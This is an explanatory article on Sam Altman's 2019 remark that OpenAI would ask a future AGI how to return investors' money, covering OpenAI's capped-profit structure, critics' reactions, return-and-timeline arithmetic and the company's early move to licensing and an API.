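# Sam Altman's 2019 plan to ask a future AGI how to return investors' money

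## What did Altman say in 2019, and why could OpenAI offer investors such a plan?

In May 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, told an audience that OpenAI did not know how it would ever earn money. He said it planned to build a generally intelligent machine and then ask it how to do so. Altman was speaking with the journalist Connie Loizos at an event for StrictlyVC, a newsletter about venture capital. OpenAI had around 100 employees and no product, and it had just begun to take money from investors on unusual terms it called "capped profit".

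*AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, quotes the exchange from a recording posted on May 18, 2019. Loizos remarked that OpenAI was "so amorphous" and yet was a business, and asked whether it would license its technology or customize algorithms for paying clients. "The honest answer is that we have no idea," Altman replied. He said that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no plans to get any. It had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had a generally intelligent system, it would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". When people laughed, Altman granted that it sounded like an episode of *Silicon Valley*, a television comedy about start-ups, and told them that laughing was all right. "But it is what I actually believe is gonna happen," he said.

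Altman did not define "soft promise", but the phrase most naturally means a statement of intent, with no date or amount and nothing an investor could enforce. OpenAI's terms for investors fit that reading. They also give good reason to think Altman meant what he said, because OpenAI had published most of the plan two months earlier.

### OpenAI before the interview

The "generally intelligent system" was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison traced that text back to at least March 11, 2019, so OpenAI was using this definition when Altman spoke. (A draft from the week before the charter came out had "creative work", a narrower test.) A system that met the definition would outperform people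 at most paid work, which presumably includes finding a company a source of income. Someone who expected OpenAI to build such a system therefore had less reason to worry about a business plan in the meantime.

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In a timeline published while Musk was suing it, OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing. It was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and even the simple one-against-one version used more than a thousand processor cores per experiment. In July 2017 Sutskever, who led the research, asked for a cluster of 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600. The cluster would cost no more than $12 million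 to buy and $5 to $6 million to run for a year, but he expected hardware costs to grow exponentially every year and estimated that reaching AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total.

Donations fell far short of that. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, an article for *Fortune*, says OpenAI had a $1 billion endowment from wealthy backers, chiefly Musk. This seems to confuse pledges with cash. OpenAI (2025), in a court filing against Musk, says he himself pledged $1 billion and never met the pledge, "not even close". OpenAI had an obvious interest in playing down Musk's donations, but tax data support its account. Civic Intelligence, a website with data from nonprofits' tax filings, lists the nonprofit's 2018 revenue as $50.0 million and its expenses as $51.5 million. At that rate of spending, Sutskever's $10 billion would have lasted OpenAI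 nearly 200 years.

Those tax figures may look like a contradiction of Altman's claim that OpenAI had never made any revenue. They are not, or at least not on their own, because American charities count gifts as revenue on their tax forms. For 2019 the breakdown is available: in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the column for the previous year has $33.6 million in contributions and nothing from services. (By then most of the staff worked for the new company, whose accounts are separate.)

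OpenAI had to pay for researchers as well as computing. Kahn points out that leading researchers earned salaries ranging from the mid-six figures to seven figures, and OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. Many rival labs belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, so they did not pay market rates for servers. Musk, the largest early donor, reduced his commitment and left the board in early 2018.

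*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit and show what else OpenAI had considered.

- **A sale of digital tokens to the public.** OpenAI's safety staff had concerns about this in January 2018, and Musk refused to support it, predicting a "massive loss of credibility".
- **Absorption into Tesla.** Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, proposed that Tesla should serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". OpenAI turned Musk down.
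- **A product.** Karpathy thought that building one from scratch "would steal focus from AI research" and take a long time, and that investors might push in the wrong directions.
- **More donations.** Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that potential backers had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing.

That left investors, and by March 2018 Altman was working on a deal in which four or five large companies would invest for a return of at most 50 times their money, to be paid "if OpenAI does get to some semblance of money-making AGI". Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, described the deal in a message to Musk. The cap on returns and the idea that AGI would generate them were therefore more than a year old when Loizos asked her question.

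In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough cash for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Musk replied nine days later that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions per year immediately "or forget it". In the spring of 2019, Altman still lacked the money to scale up, and revenue from a small product would have helped little.

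### The terms of OpenAI LP

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership (OpenAI, 2019). In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners have a financial stake but little say in how it is run. The original nonprofit ("OpenAI Nonprofit") was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

OpenAI Nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, whose primary legal duty was to advance the aims of the charter. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that this duty came before their own financial interest, even if it cost them their entire stake. For example, the charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI told investors in the announcement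 that it was willing to merge with such an organization even if they got nothing.

OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at a limit each investor negotiated in advance. In the first round the limit was 100 times the sum invested, which OpenAI called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. Employees' stakes were capped too, and everything above the caps belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. OpenAI expected the nonprofit's share to be by far the largest if it succeeded, because it would then create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

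The nonprofit's board, not the investors, decided on payouts, and only board members without a stake in the partnership could take part in that decision. Only a minority of the board could hold stakes at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight members in March 2019. These rules mattered from the start because Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board, and his charitable foundation was one of the two first-round investors that OpenAI named. The other was the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. Altman later described the board's power in stronger terms, telling Musk in October 2022 that it could "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

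OpenAI also kept the right to change the design "as the world changes", and it has done so. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

The announcement covers revenue only briefly. OpenAI would work exclusively on new AI technology, not commercial products. It had flexibility about how to produce a return in the long run, "but we hope to figure that out only once we've created safe AGI". This plan had been on OpenAI's website since March when the StrictlyVC audience laughed at it in May. Altman's only addition was that the AGI itself would work out how to produce the return.

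Altman also left out that OpenAI had at least thought about licensing. On March 6 he had sent Musk a draft of the announcement, in which the sentence about waiting for safe AGI ended by saying in parentheses that OpenAI was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim". The published version omits this. Licensing was the first possibility Loizos raised some ten weeks later, when Altman told her that OpenAI had no idea. His email to Musk also mentioned talks about a multibillion-dollar investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, in a deal that did involve licensing. I would not call Altman's answer in May false on this evidence, since an option in a draft is not a plan, but it made OpenAI's thinking sound less developed than it was.

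### A worked example

As a hypothetical example of how the cap works, suppose that first-round investors put in a total of $100 million, with returns capped at 100 times their investment. They could receive at most $10 billion. Suppose also that they collect everything until they reach that limit, and that no employees or later investors have claims of their own.

If investors put in *I* at a cap multiple of *c*, and the board decides to distribute *D*, investors receive the smaller of *D* and *c* × *I*. OpenAI Nonprofit receives the rest.

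| Available to distribute | Investors receive | Multiple of their investment | OpenAI Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 50 | nothing |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 100 | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 100 | $990 billion |

At a total of $5 billion, the cap has no effect. Investors have made 50 times their money, an excellent return for almost any venture fund, and the nonprofit has nothing. The nonprofit gets more than half only when the total passes $20 billion, and at $1 trillion it gets 99 percent. The cap therefore matters only if OpenAI becomes one of the most lucrative enterprises in history, and OpenAI's statement that most of the value would go to everyone applied only to that case. Claims by employees and later investors would raise the total needed before the nonprofit received anything.

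The same numbers help explain why somemight accept the offer. If an investor thinks OpenAI will either pay the full 100 times or pay nothing, a 1 percent chance of success is enough to break even on average, because 1 percent of 100 is 1. If the payout takes ten years and the investor could have earned 10 percent a year elsewhere, the money would have grown about 2.6 times, so the necessary chance rises to about 2.6 percent. Under the 50-times cap that Altman had in mind in 2018, both figures double. An investor could therefore accept the offer without thinking the plan was likely to work or knowing where the revenue would come from, as long as they saw at least a few percent chance that OpenAI would build AGI and its board would then pay out.

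That last condition is easy to overlook, but the board had no obligation to pay. Still, some investors had other reasons for giving money. Zilis reported in 2018 that the interested companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", presumably meaning early access to the technology. Hoffman's money came through a charitable foundation. Merchant argues that after a decade of very low interest rates, Silicon Valley investors were used to backing grand ambitions without sound business plans. I find this plausible as a description of the mood, but it explains less about OpenAI in particular. By Merchant's account, the Federal Reserve had begun to raise rates in December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, and most companies that raised money in those years could at least describe what they meant to sell.

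### The warnings to investors

OpenAI told investors not to count on a return. The best-known wordings of this warning came after 2019, though writers often quote them as if they dated from that year.

The earliest clear statement of what investors could expect is in Altman's email to Musk of March 6, 2019, five days before the announcement. Altman wrote that the company had raised its first round in such a way that all investors were clear "that they should never expect a profit". This is his own summary, and he had some reason to put it strongly, since Musk was a former donor who might well have objected to a profit motive. Still, the announcement supports the gist. It said that OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees opened with big purple boxes about the priority of the mission, and it reproduced one of them.

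OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (April 10, 2023) includes a notice that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to do so. The notice also leaves the company free to put all of its cash flow into research. Its wording must differ from what the first investors signed, because it refers to a "Company" and its "Members", while the 2019 notice referred to a general partner and limited partners. But the principle had not changed. In its 2021 tax return, OpenAI reported that the partnership agreement had to give OpenAI's charitable purposes priority over maximizing profits for the other participants.

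OpenAI's most famous warning to investors is that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The version usually quoted is also a later text, about OpenAI Global, LLC, a successor to the 2019 partnership. In it, OpenAI warns investors that they could lose everything they put in. It also gives a more unusual reason to treat the money as a gift, which is that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The break-even calculations above assume that a dollar will still be worth having after AGI arrives, which OpenAI was not willing to promise.

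## Why was the plan mocked, and were the objections sound?

People mocked OpenAI's plan before Altman described it on stage, and the early jokes were about the 100-times cap on returns. On March 11, 2019, the day OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, the technology news site TechCrunch likened the offer to "great terms on Martian real estate (buy now before it's crowded!)". Generous terms are worth little if the profits never arrive. TechCrunch understood why some people thought the profits were "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have done as well, and left open whether OpenAI's leaders were "confidence workers, or merely confident ones". But it conceded that if anyone could build AGI, it would probably be people with large budgets and enormous computing power, which was OpenAI's own reason for wanting investors.

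The AI researcher Alex Irpan described his field's reactions a day later in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He did not share the post widely at the time because "lots of people were yelling". The reactions ranged from "yeah makes sense" to "wow WTF this is bullshit". Many of the angry people felt betrayed that a nonprofit had turned to profit, and asked what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap on returns to 1,000 times the investment. Irpan also saw the reaction as a continuation of the quarrel over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI had announced that February but declined to release in full because it might be dangerous. Critics had called that decision a publicity stunt, and they saw the new company the same way.

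Few written reactions from 2019 address the May remark itself. The audience laughed, but Loizos's TechCrunch article, published three days after the interview, was friendly. In the excerpt that opens Mind Matters' *#2 Computers Can Be As Smart As Humans If We Crowdfund Them!*, she calls it an open question whether OpenAI could attract the billions it wanted, but guesses that it would, if only because Altman was "a force of nature" who had easily charmed the crowd.

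The rest of that Mind Matters page, from January 2021, is much less friendly. The Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which champions "human exceptionalism", publishes the site. Its director, Robert J. Marks, and his colleague Eric Holloway ranked Altman's "leap of faith" second among the 12 most overhyped AI ideas of 2020. They did not discuss the plan to ask AGI for a return. Holloway found the cap "pretty hilarious", but he thought it was more absurd to believe that AI could match human intelligence and then keep improving itself, which he called a "perpetual motion machine for computer science". He considered Altman "the logical conclusion of a crazy movement" rather than crazy himself. Holloway said Altman's claims would be correct if the movement's premise were true.

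Loizos interviewed Altman again in January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), she said that "we all thought" he was being hyperbolic in 2019, but that he was "dead serious". She then read the remark back to him and recalled the laughter. An audience member also recalled being "highly skeptical" the first time. Both had the benefit of hindsight, and Loizos conceded only that Altman had meant what he said. That still matters, because much of the mockery had assumed that nobody could mean it.

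The best-known joke about the plan dates from December 2025, when Matt Levine, who writes the *Money Stuff* column for Bloomberg, summed it up as "We will create God and then ask it for money" (Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users (Correct)*). The line is Levine's, and it exaggerates what Altman said, since a system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI and still fall well short of God. Levine had quoted Altman's remark on October 15, as OpenAI's explanation of its "revenue model" in a "famous" interview (Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Has a Business Plan*). In December he also recalled his joke from October that OpenAI's apparent moves into advertising, affiliate shopping links and porn were just what a language model trained on the internet would suggest. That joke was about how banal the machine's answer would be, whereas people in 2019 had laughed at the idea that OpenAI would ever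 have a machine to ask.

### Raising money without a business model

The laughter in 2019 reflected a sensible rule that a company should know how it will earn money before asking for any. Altman knew the rule well because he had just stepped down from running Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups. Fortune (2023) reports that he later told John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that "OpenAI went against all of the YC advice". OpenAI had taken four and a half years to launch a product and had built its technology without any idea who the customers would be.

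The best reply is that investors often fund research before there is a product. Merchant notes that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, raised $124 million in May 2021, nearly two years before it released its chatbot Claude. Investors can also make money when someone buys the company, even if it never finds customers. Google bought the AI lab DeepMind for $500 million in 2014, two years after Musk invested $5 million in it.

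These precedents help OpenAI's case less than they seem to. By the time Anthropic raised its money, OpenAI was already selling access to its models, so investors had some evidence of a market. A sale like DeepMind's was also less likely for OpenAI, because a nonprofit board with a duty to its charter controlled the company. Drug development is a closer comparison in one way, since it also takes years of spending before any sales. But a drug company can say which patients it hopes to treat and estimate how many there are, and Altman could offer no similar account of OpenAI's future customers. The objection was therefore a good reason to regard OpenAI as an unusually risky investment, but not to conclude that nobody should invest.

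### Relying on AGI to pay for AGI

Under the plan, investors would pay for OpenAI's research and AGI's earnings would repay them afterwards, much as sales of a drug repay the people who funded its trials. This can sound circular, but it was not, because OpenAI would not need AGI's earnings to finish building AGI.

The plan's real weakness was that it depended entirely on one uncertain invention, and Altman described no fallback. Even building AGI might not have been enough to repay investors, since a competitor with its own AGI could ask it the same question.

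Marks and Holloway went further and argued that the invention was impossible. Their comparison with a perpetual motion machine is weak, because such a machine would have to produce energy without taking any in, whereas an AI system takes in electricity, data and the results of whatever it tries. Altman's plan also did not require endless self-improvement, only a system better than people at finding and running a business. Marks added that AI had yet to be creative, and Holloway saw "zero creativity" in systems such as GPT. Those claims look much weaker now. Altman told Loizos in 2023 that people had once expected creative work to be the last thing AI would manage, if it ever did, and that events seemed to be going in "exactly the opposite direction".

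Irpan's view of this dispute is more convincing. He thought OpenAI's behavior made sense for people who believed AGI might arrive fairly soon, through a great deal of computing and a few new insights. Such people would want money for hardware and staff, would have to give investors a reason to provide it, and would add a cap on returns and a nonprofit board to protect the mission. They did not have to think AGI was likely. Irpan said the people who accepted the restructuring mostly saw AGI as a serious near-term possibility, by which he meant something like "at least 5%".

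He was not an AGI enthusiast himself. In March 2019 he gave a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2045, and he had moved that date up to 2035 by the time he published the post. If AGI did not come soon, he expected investors to lose their money and the world to get some interesting research, perhaps in place of other speculative projects.

A small chance of a very large payoff can justify an investment, and venture capital depends on this. The usual worry is that a promoter can make any long shot look attractive by describing a bigger prize. The 100-times cap on investors' returns, which critics mocked, limited how far OpenAI could do this. Anyone who put the chance of success well below 1 percent should still have declined, however rich AGI might make the company. By the same arithmetic, the 10-times cap that TechCrunch suggested would have made sense only to investors who thought success at least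 10 percent likely, and few people outside OpenAI would have said that in 2019.

### A promise with no date

Altman did not say when OpenAI would have its generally intelligent system, so nobody could ever show that he was wrong. If the system had not arrived by 2050, OpenAI could say that it was still working on it. This criticism is correct if the remark is treated as a forecast.

The missing date also matters financially, because money that earns 10 percent a year grows a hundredfold in about 48 years. An investor who could earn that rate elsewhere would lose out if OpenAI took longer than 48 years to pay, even if it paid the full 100 times the investment.

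In OpenAI's defense, it had disclosed its terms and told investors not to count on a profit. Irpan had no sympathy for any who might lose their money: "They knew the risks. If they didn't, they'd be bad VCs." Levine made a similar point in a satirical passage from November 2023, quoted in Willison (2023). In it, OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, and its board hands the investors a check for their capped return and says "bye". The investors protest but have no legal recourse, because "that is what they agreed to". A year later, in *Palantir Delivers the Tendies*, Levine (2024) wrote that he thinks "a lot" about OpenAI's advice to treat an investment as a donation.

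OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a profit, which is a good answer to the charge that it deceived them. But the warning makes the plan even harder to test, because a total loss is as consistent with OpenAI's promise as a hundredfold gain.

### AGI as a story for investors

Some critics suspected that OpenAI talked about AGI mainly to raise money. Irpan, who had noticed this suspicion in March 2019, thought the critics understood OpenAI's argument but took it for a pretext to keep the company solvent. As he put it, "they don't think OpenAI believes their own argument". He thought each side wrongly assumed that the other must see the world as it did.

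Merchant has since made the fullest version of the case, which does not depend on anyone lying. He starts with the term "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy said in 1973 he had coined while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. Merchant argues that by the 2010s "AI" had become too familiar to excite investors, and "AGI" took its place.

Merchant then goes through OpenAI's announcements and finds that the term "AGI" appears most often when the company is raising money or needs to remind the press what is at stake. AGI was central to the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, two months after it announced Musk's departure. The term was prominent again when OpenAI launched the capped-profit company, and in July 2019 it was in the headline about Microsoft's $1 billion investment. In that announcement, OpenAI imagined a tool with the combined skills of "Curie, Turing, and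 Bach". Merchant thinks the story also helps OpenAI sell software, because managers who want to cut labor costs will be interested in a company that says it is close to automating most work.

According to Merchant, low interest rates had made investors ready to accept such a story. He calls OpenAI the "apotheosis" of a trend that included Uber and WeWork, which lost money every year but promised enormous scale. On this view, Altman could be frank with Loizos because the lack of a business model "wasn't a pressing issue".

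Merchant sees "no reason to doubt" that Altman was answering earnestly. Merchant considers it "immaterial" to his own argument whether OpenAI's leaders believe in the dangers of AI, because the dangers make good marketing either way. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote the OpenAI book *Empire of AI*, is less sure about Altman. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she says it is "really hard to figure out" whether he is a believer or has just found such beliefs politically useful.

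Early evidence suggests that Altman was sincere. In June 2015 he told Musk that the mission of their proposed lab would be "to create the first general AI", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That email is weaker evidence than it looks, since Musk was the obvious person to pay for the lab. Altman's blog post from February 2015, before he had proposed the lab to Musk, is stronger evidence. In it he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Irpan also doubted that OpenAI was a fraud like Theranos, the blood-testing company that deceived its investors, because he thought its researchers would quickly leave for other labs if it were.

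Merchant's evidence about timing is less persuasive than it looks, because OpenAI was seeking money almost continuously from early 2018 to mid-2019. Nearly anything it published about AGI then would have appeared close to the time of a funding deal. Merchant also points out that when OpenAI announced a much larger, $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023, its statement did not explicitly mention AGI. By then it had ChatGPT to show investors. This suggests a narrower version of his claim, that the AGI story mattered most while OpenAI had nothing to sell, as in May 2019.

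His point about interest rates needs a similar qualification. Low rates may have helped OpenAI find its first investors, but the much larger sums came after rates had risen. By the figures he cites, venture investment in generative AI rose from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $17.8 billion in 2023, after funding for other start-ups had cooled.

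## What did the remark imply about when AGI would arrive?

Altman gave no date for AGI in the remark, and his words are consistent with a wait of five years or fifty. But if returns had to wait for AGI, investors either expected it soon enough to justify the wait or saw their money as close to a gift. Other interviews from the period suggest that Altman thought AGI had a serious chance of arriving within a few decades, and that he did not much care when in that period it arrived.

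### How long could investors afford to wait?

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their stake. If an investor received that maximum in a single payout, the yearly return would be 58 percent if the payout came after 10 years, 26 percent after 20 and 17 percent after 30. Most investors would be pleased with even 17 percent a year if the payout were certain.

It was far from certain, so suppose also that the investor wants an average return of 20 percent a year to make up for the risk. (The 20 percent is an assumption, and investors differ.) A dollar that grows by 20 percent a year becomes 1.2^*T* dollars after *T* years. If *p* is the chance of success, the offer is worth taking only if 100 × *p* is at least that much, or

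*p* ≥ 1.2^*T* / 100

The table shows the result for several waiting times, along with the chance needed by a more patient investor who would accept 10 percent a year.

| Years until payout | Yearly return if it comes | Chance needed at 20 percent a year | Chance needed at 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 | 36% | 15% | 4% |
| 20 | 26% | 38% | 7% |
| 25 | 20% | 95% | 11% |
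| 30 | 17% | impossible | 17% |

For an investor who requires a return of 20 percent a year, the necessary chance of success more than doubles with every five years of waiting, and beyond about 25 years even certain success is not enough. A charitable foundation like Reid Hoffman's could accept much less, because it might value the research for its own sake. A donor who only wanted to get the money back on average would need a 1 percent chance of success, however long it took.

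These waits end with the payout, so AGI would have to come sooner. The system would still have to earn the money, and OpenAI's board would have to agree to pay it out. If that took five years, an investor who could wait 15 years would need AGI within 10.

A modest chance of early AGI is enough to justify investing, so investors need not have expected AGI soon. Suppose an investor sees a 7 percent chance of the full payout in year 10, a 43 percent chance of it in year 40, and a 50 percent chance that it never comes. Discounted at 20 percent a year, the chance of the early payout is worth $1.13 today for every dollar invested, and the chance of the late one is worth about 3 cents. This investor should invest, despite thinking it 93 percent likely that no payout will come before year 40.

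Vinod Khosla, whose firm put in $50 million, is the one first-round investor who has talked about his reasons in detail. He told Obvious Ventures, another venture capital firm, that he was convinced AI would reach an inflection point but "had no idea when". He figured that if the technology made a profit, "then somehow we'd make a return". In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he says the OpenAI investment was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years. It was also the only one for which he had ever sent his fund's backers a letter of apology. He also had a political motive, which was to give the West another AI lab to compete with China's.

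Khosla told these stories after the bet had paid off, when an investor has some reason to make it sound bold. But Fortune (2023) reported that he had also told an audience the investment was "almost impossible to diligence" (to check beforehand) because of OpenAI's unusual governance. He does not sound like someone who had worked out how likely AGI needed to be in each year to justify investing. The other first-round investor that OpenAI named was Hoffman's foundation. So there is little sign that the first round depended on any particular AGI timeline.

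The calculation is even weaker evidence of what Altman believed. He could have raised money from people who were more optimistic than he was, or offered generous terms because investors were less optimistic. He may never have done the calculation. In January 2019 he described himself as "basically financially illiterate" and said he couldn't build a spreadsheet model for anything except his weight lifting.

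### What Altman said about timing around 2019

That comment comes from the economist Tyler Cowen's interview with Altman, *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (Conversations with Tyler, 2019), which also has the best evidence that Altman expected AGI fairly soon. Cowen asked whether the San Francisco Bay Area would ever allow enough building to lower house prices. Altman answered that it was hard to think much about anything else if you believed what he did about "the timeline to AGI" and its effects. He said that in the last few years he had not thought deeply about how to solve any other problem.

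The remark would be odd if Altman thought AGI was a century away, but he did not give a timeline. He also thought its effects would be so large that he might have been preoccupied with AGI even if he expected it to be distant. He told Cowen that it would generate more economic growth than all earlier technology put together. He was not generally reluctant to give dates, since he predicted in the same conversation that within the next decade nuclear fusion would produce more energy than it consumed.

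Altman had come closer to giving a date in a 2017 talk at Google, which The Singju Post transcribed. He said AI had the potential to eliminate nearly all human suffering "in the next couple of decades". He was speaking only of potential and did not mention AGI, but it is hard to see how anything much weaker could achieve that. Shortly before the talk, OpenAI's program had beaten leading human players at one-against-one Dota 2, which Altman had not expected to happen in 2017, or necessarily in 2018.

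Other comments by Altman make AGI sound remote. Six months before the StrictlyVC event, in Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on Choosing Projects, Creating Value, and Finding Purpose* (2018), he described creating AGI as a research goal that was "very far off and very hard". He said that one of his big projects that year had been figuring out how to fund such work, and that he hoped to share new structures in the first quarter of 2019 for things that would create value "on a long time frame" and in uncertain ways. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company that March. If this was the structure he had in mind, he designed it expecting AGI to take a long time.

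In October 2019, five months after the remark, Altman said at a TechCrunch conference that OpenAI had "an enormously difficult challenge" ahead. Vanian (2019) reports in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* that Altman still thought AI had already surpassed what he believed possible when OpenAI was starting out. He compared having software that could learn to "figuring out how to go to the moon". Vanian notes that several AI experts thought AGI was decades away or more. An investor who agreed with them and wanted 20 percent a year would have needed at least a 38 percent chance of success, so most should have declined.

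Altman's fullest comments on timing from this period are in Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, from a conference in February 2020. He said that OpenAI worked on "a very long time horizon" and that the field was probably "missing some big ideas". But he said that the scale of the largest AI models had grown about eightfold a year for eight years, and he expected this to continue for about five more, which would be a further increase of about 33,000 times. He thought people were too quick to predict that progress would stop, and by default he assumed that such curves would "keep going for a while at least".

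The interviewer, Shawn Hansen, then recalled that in earlier talks Altman had treated the difference between 10 and 30 years as ultimately unimportant. Altman replied, "I think that is the dumbest debate in Silicon Valley."

This explains how he could call AGI "very far off" and still find it hard to think about anything else. Thirty years, though long for a research project, is a short time to prepare for what he expected to be a bigger change than the agricultural, industrial and computer revolutions combined. The difference between 10 and 30 years could matter little to someone who cared mainly about the change itself.

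Altman found the debate about when AGI would arrive very dumb, but the timing was the most important number in his offer to investors. For someone who wants 20 percent a year, a hundredfold payout after 10 years justifies the investment at a 6 percent chance of success, while the same payout after 30 years does not justify it even if success is certain.

### The vote among OpenAI's staff

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when they believed AGI would arrive. Their estimates differed widely, but half the lab bet that it was "likely to happen within 15 years", or by about 2035, given that MIT Technology Review published the article in February 2020.

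This fits the offer to investors fairly well. An investor who wants 20 percent a year over a 15-year wait needs a 15 percent chance of being paid in full. If "likely" means at least 50 percent, the investor would also have to believe that, if AGI came in time, OpenAI had about a three in ten chance of building it and paying the maximum. Someone with the typical view inside OpenAI could have believed that without being unusually confident in the company.

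The vote is weak evidence about when AGI would actually arrive. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company that exists to build it, and Hao says the staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond. It is also only indirect evidence of Altman's view, since her report does not give his answer. But it is the closest thing to a numerical estimate from inside OpenAI at the time, and its result falls between the 10 and 30 years that he refused to argue about.

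### What Altman has said since

Altman became more specific once OpenAI had products that people used. When he returned to StrictlyVC in January 2023, he said he thought the world was heading for short timelines and a slow takeoff. A timeline is the time until AGI exists, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff takes years, which gives people time to adjust, while a fast one might take only days or months. Altman considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination.

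Altman did not say so, but an early answer from AGI would also be best for investors, who could collect their returns sooner and while money still worked in the usual way. He was not sure that it always would. In an interview published that February, which Fortune (2023) quotes, he said that if AGI fully arrived he could imagine "all these ways that it breaks capitalism".

In 2024, Altman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*) that he expected "quite capable" systems, a more cautious phrase than AGI, by the end of the decade and possibly somewhat sooner. In January 2025, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as it had traditionally understood the term. When rumors spread later that month that OpenAI had already built AGI, he wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and told fans to cut their expectations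 "100x", according to Fortune (2025).

By then Altman was also making predictions about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware* (2025), a transcript of a June talk, he expected it "in 10 or 20 years" unless something went hugely wrong. That December, in a post for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, he called it "almost certain" within ten more years, or by about 2035. In 2020, half of OpenAI's staff had thought that AGI, a much less capable technology, was likely by about the same date. In July 2026 Altman said that AGI was "very close".

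These statements are hard to compare because Altman has not kept to one definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", but Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, used a looser test, according to The Decoder: whether a system can generalize and take over human work in many areas. According to the same article, Altman said that people would have accepted ChatGPT as an AGI ten years earlier, and that it was "great that the goalposts keep getting moved" because this made OpenAI work harder. He thought people would have to agree on a definition within the next decade, if not sooner. In the summer of 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term", according to a *Fortune* report quoted in the newsletter enlightenedspectator.

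A lower bar for AGI could explain part of the apparent shortening of Altman's timeline. Saying in 2026 that AGI is "very close" would be a bold claim under the charter's definition, but a much milder one if AGI means a system that can take over work in many areas. The 2019 plan depended on OpenAI's system being able to work out how to earn investors a return, whether or not that system was called AGI.

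## Did OpenAI's money come the way Altman said it would?

OpenAI's money mostly did not come the way Altman said it would. The company was earning money years before he was willing to say it had built AGI, and people rather than a machine worked out how. But Altman was right that OpenAI would build a general technology first and find a business for it afterwards. In 2019 he also promised investors a return, which is different from revenue. OpenAI now has plenty of revenue but no profit, so most of its investors' gains are on paper.

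### From licensing to ChatGPT

Altman's statement that OpenAI had no plans for revenue was out of date within about nine weeks. On July 22, 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

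Greg Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would not do so if it went against the mission. Microsoft received a "significant but not majority" stake, with a cap on its returns that OpenAI declined to disclose. Kahn pointed out that some of the $1 billion might go back to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing. The deal already departed from what Altman had told Loizos, because it let OpenAI earn money from systems well short of AGI.

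OpenAI held off on building a product for less than eleven months. On June 11, 2020, it released an API, which let other companies' software use its models for a fee. Developers sent text to GPT-3, the language model behind the API, and received a continuation. A few examples were often enough to show the model what to do. OpenAI (2020) described the API as "a revenue source to help us cover costs in pursuit of our mission". It also said the API had pushed it to "sharpen our focus" on general-purpose AI, though a year earlier it had expected a product to weaken that focus.

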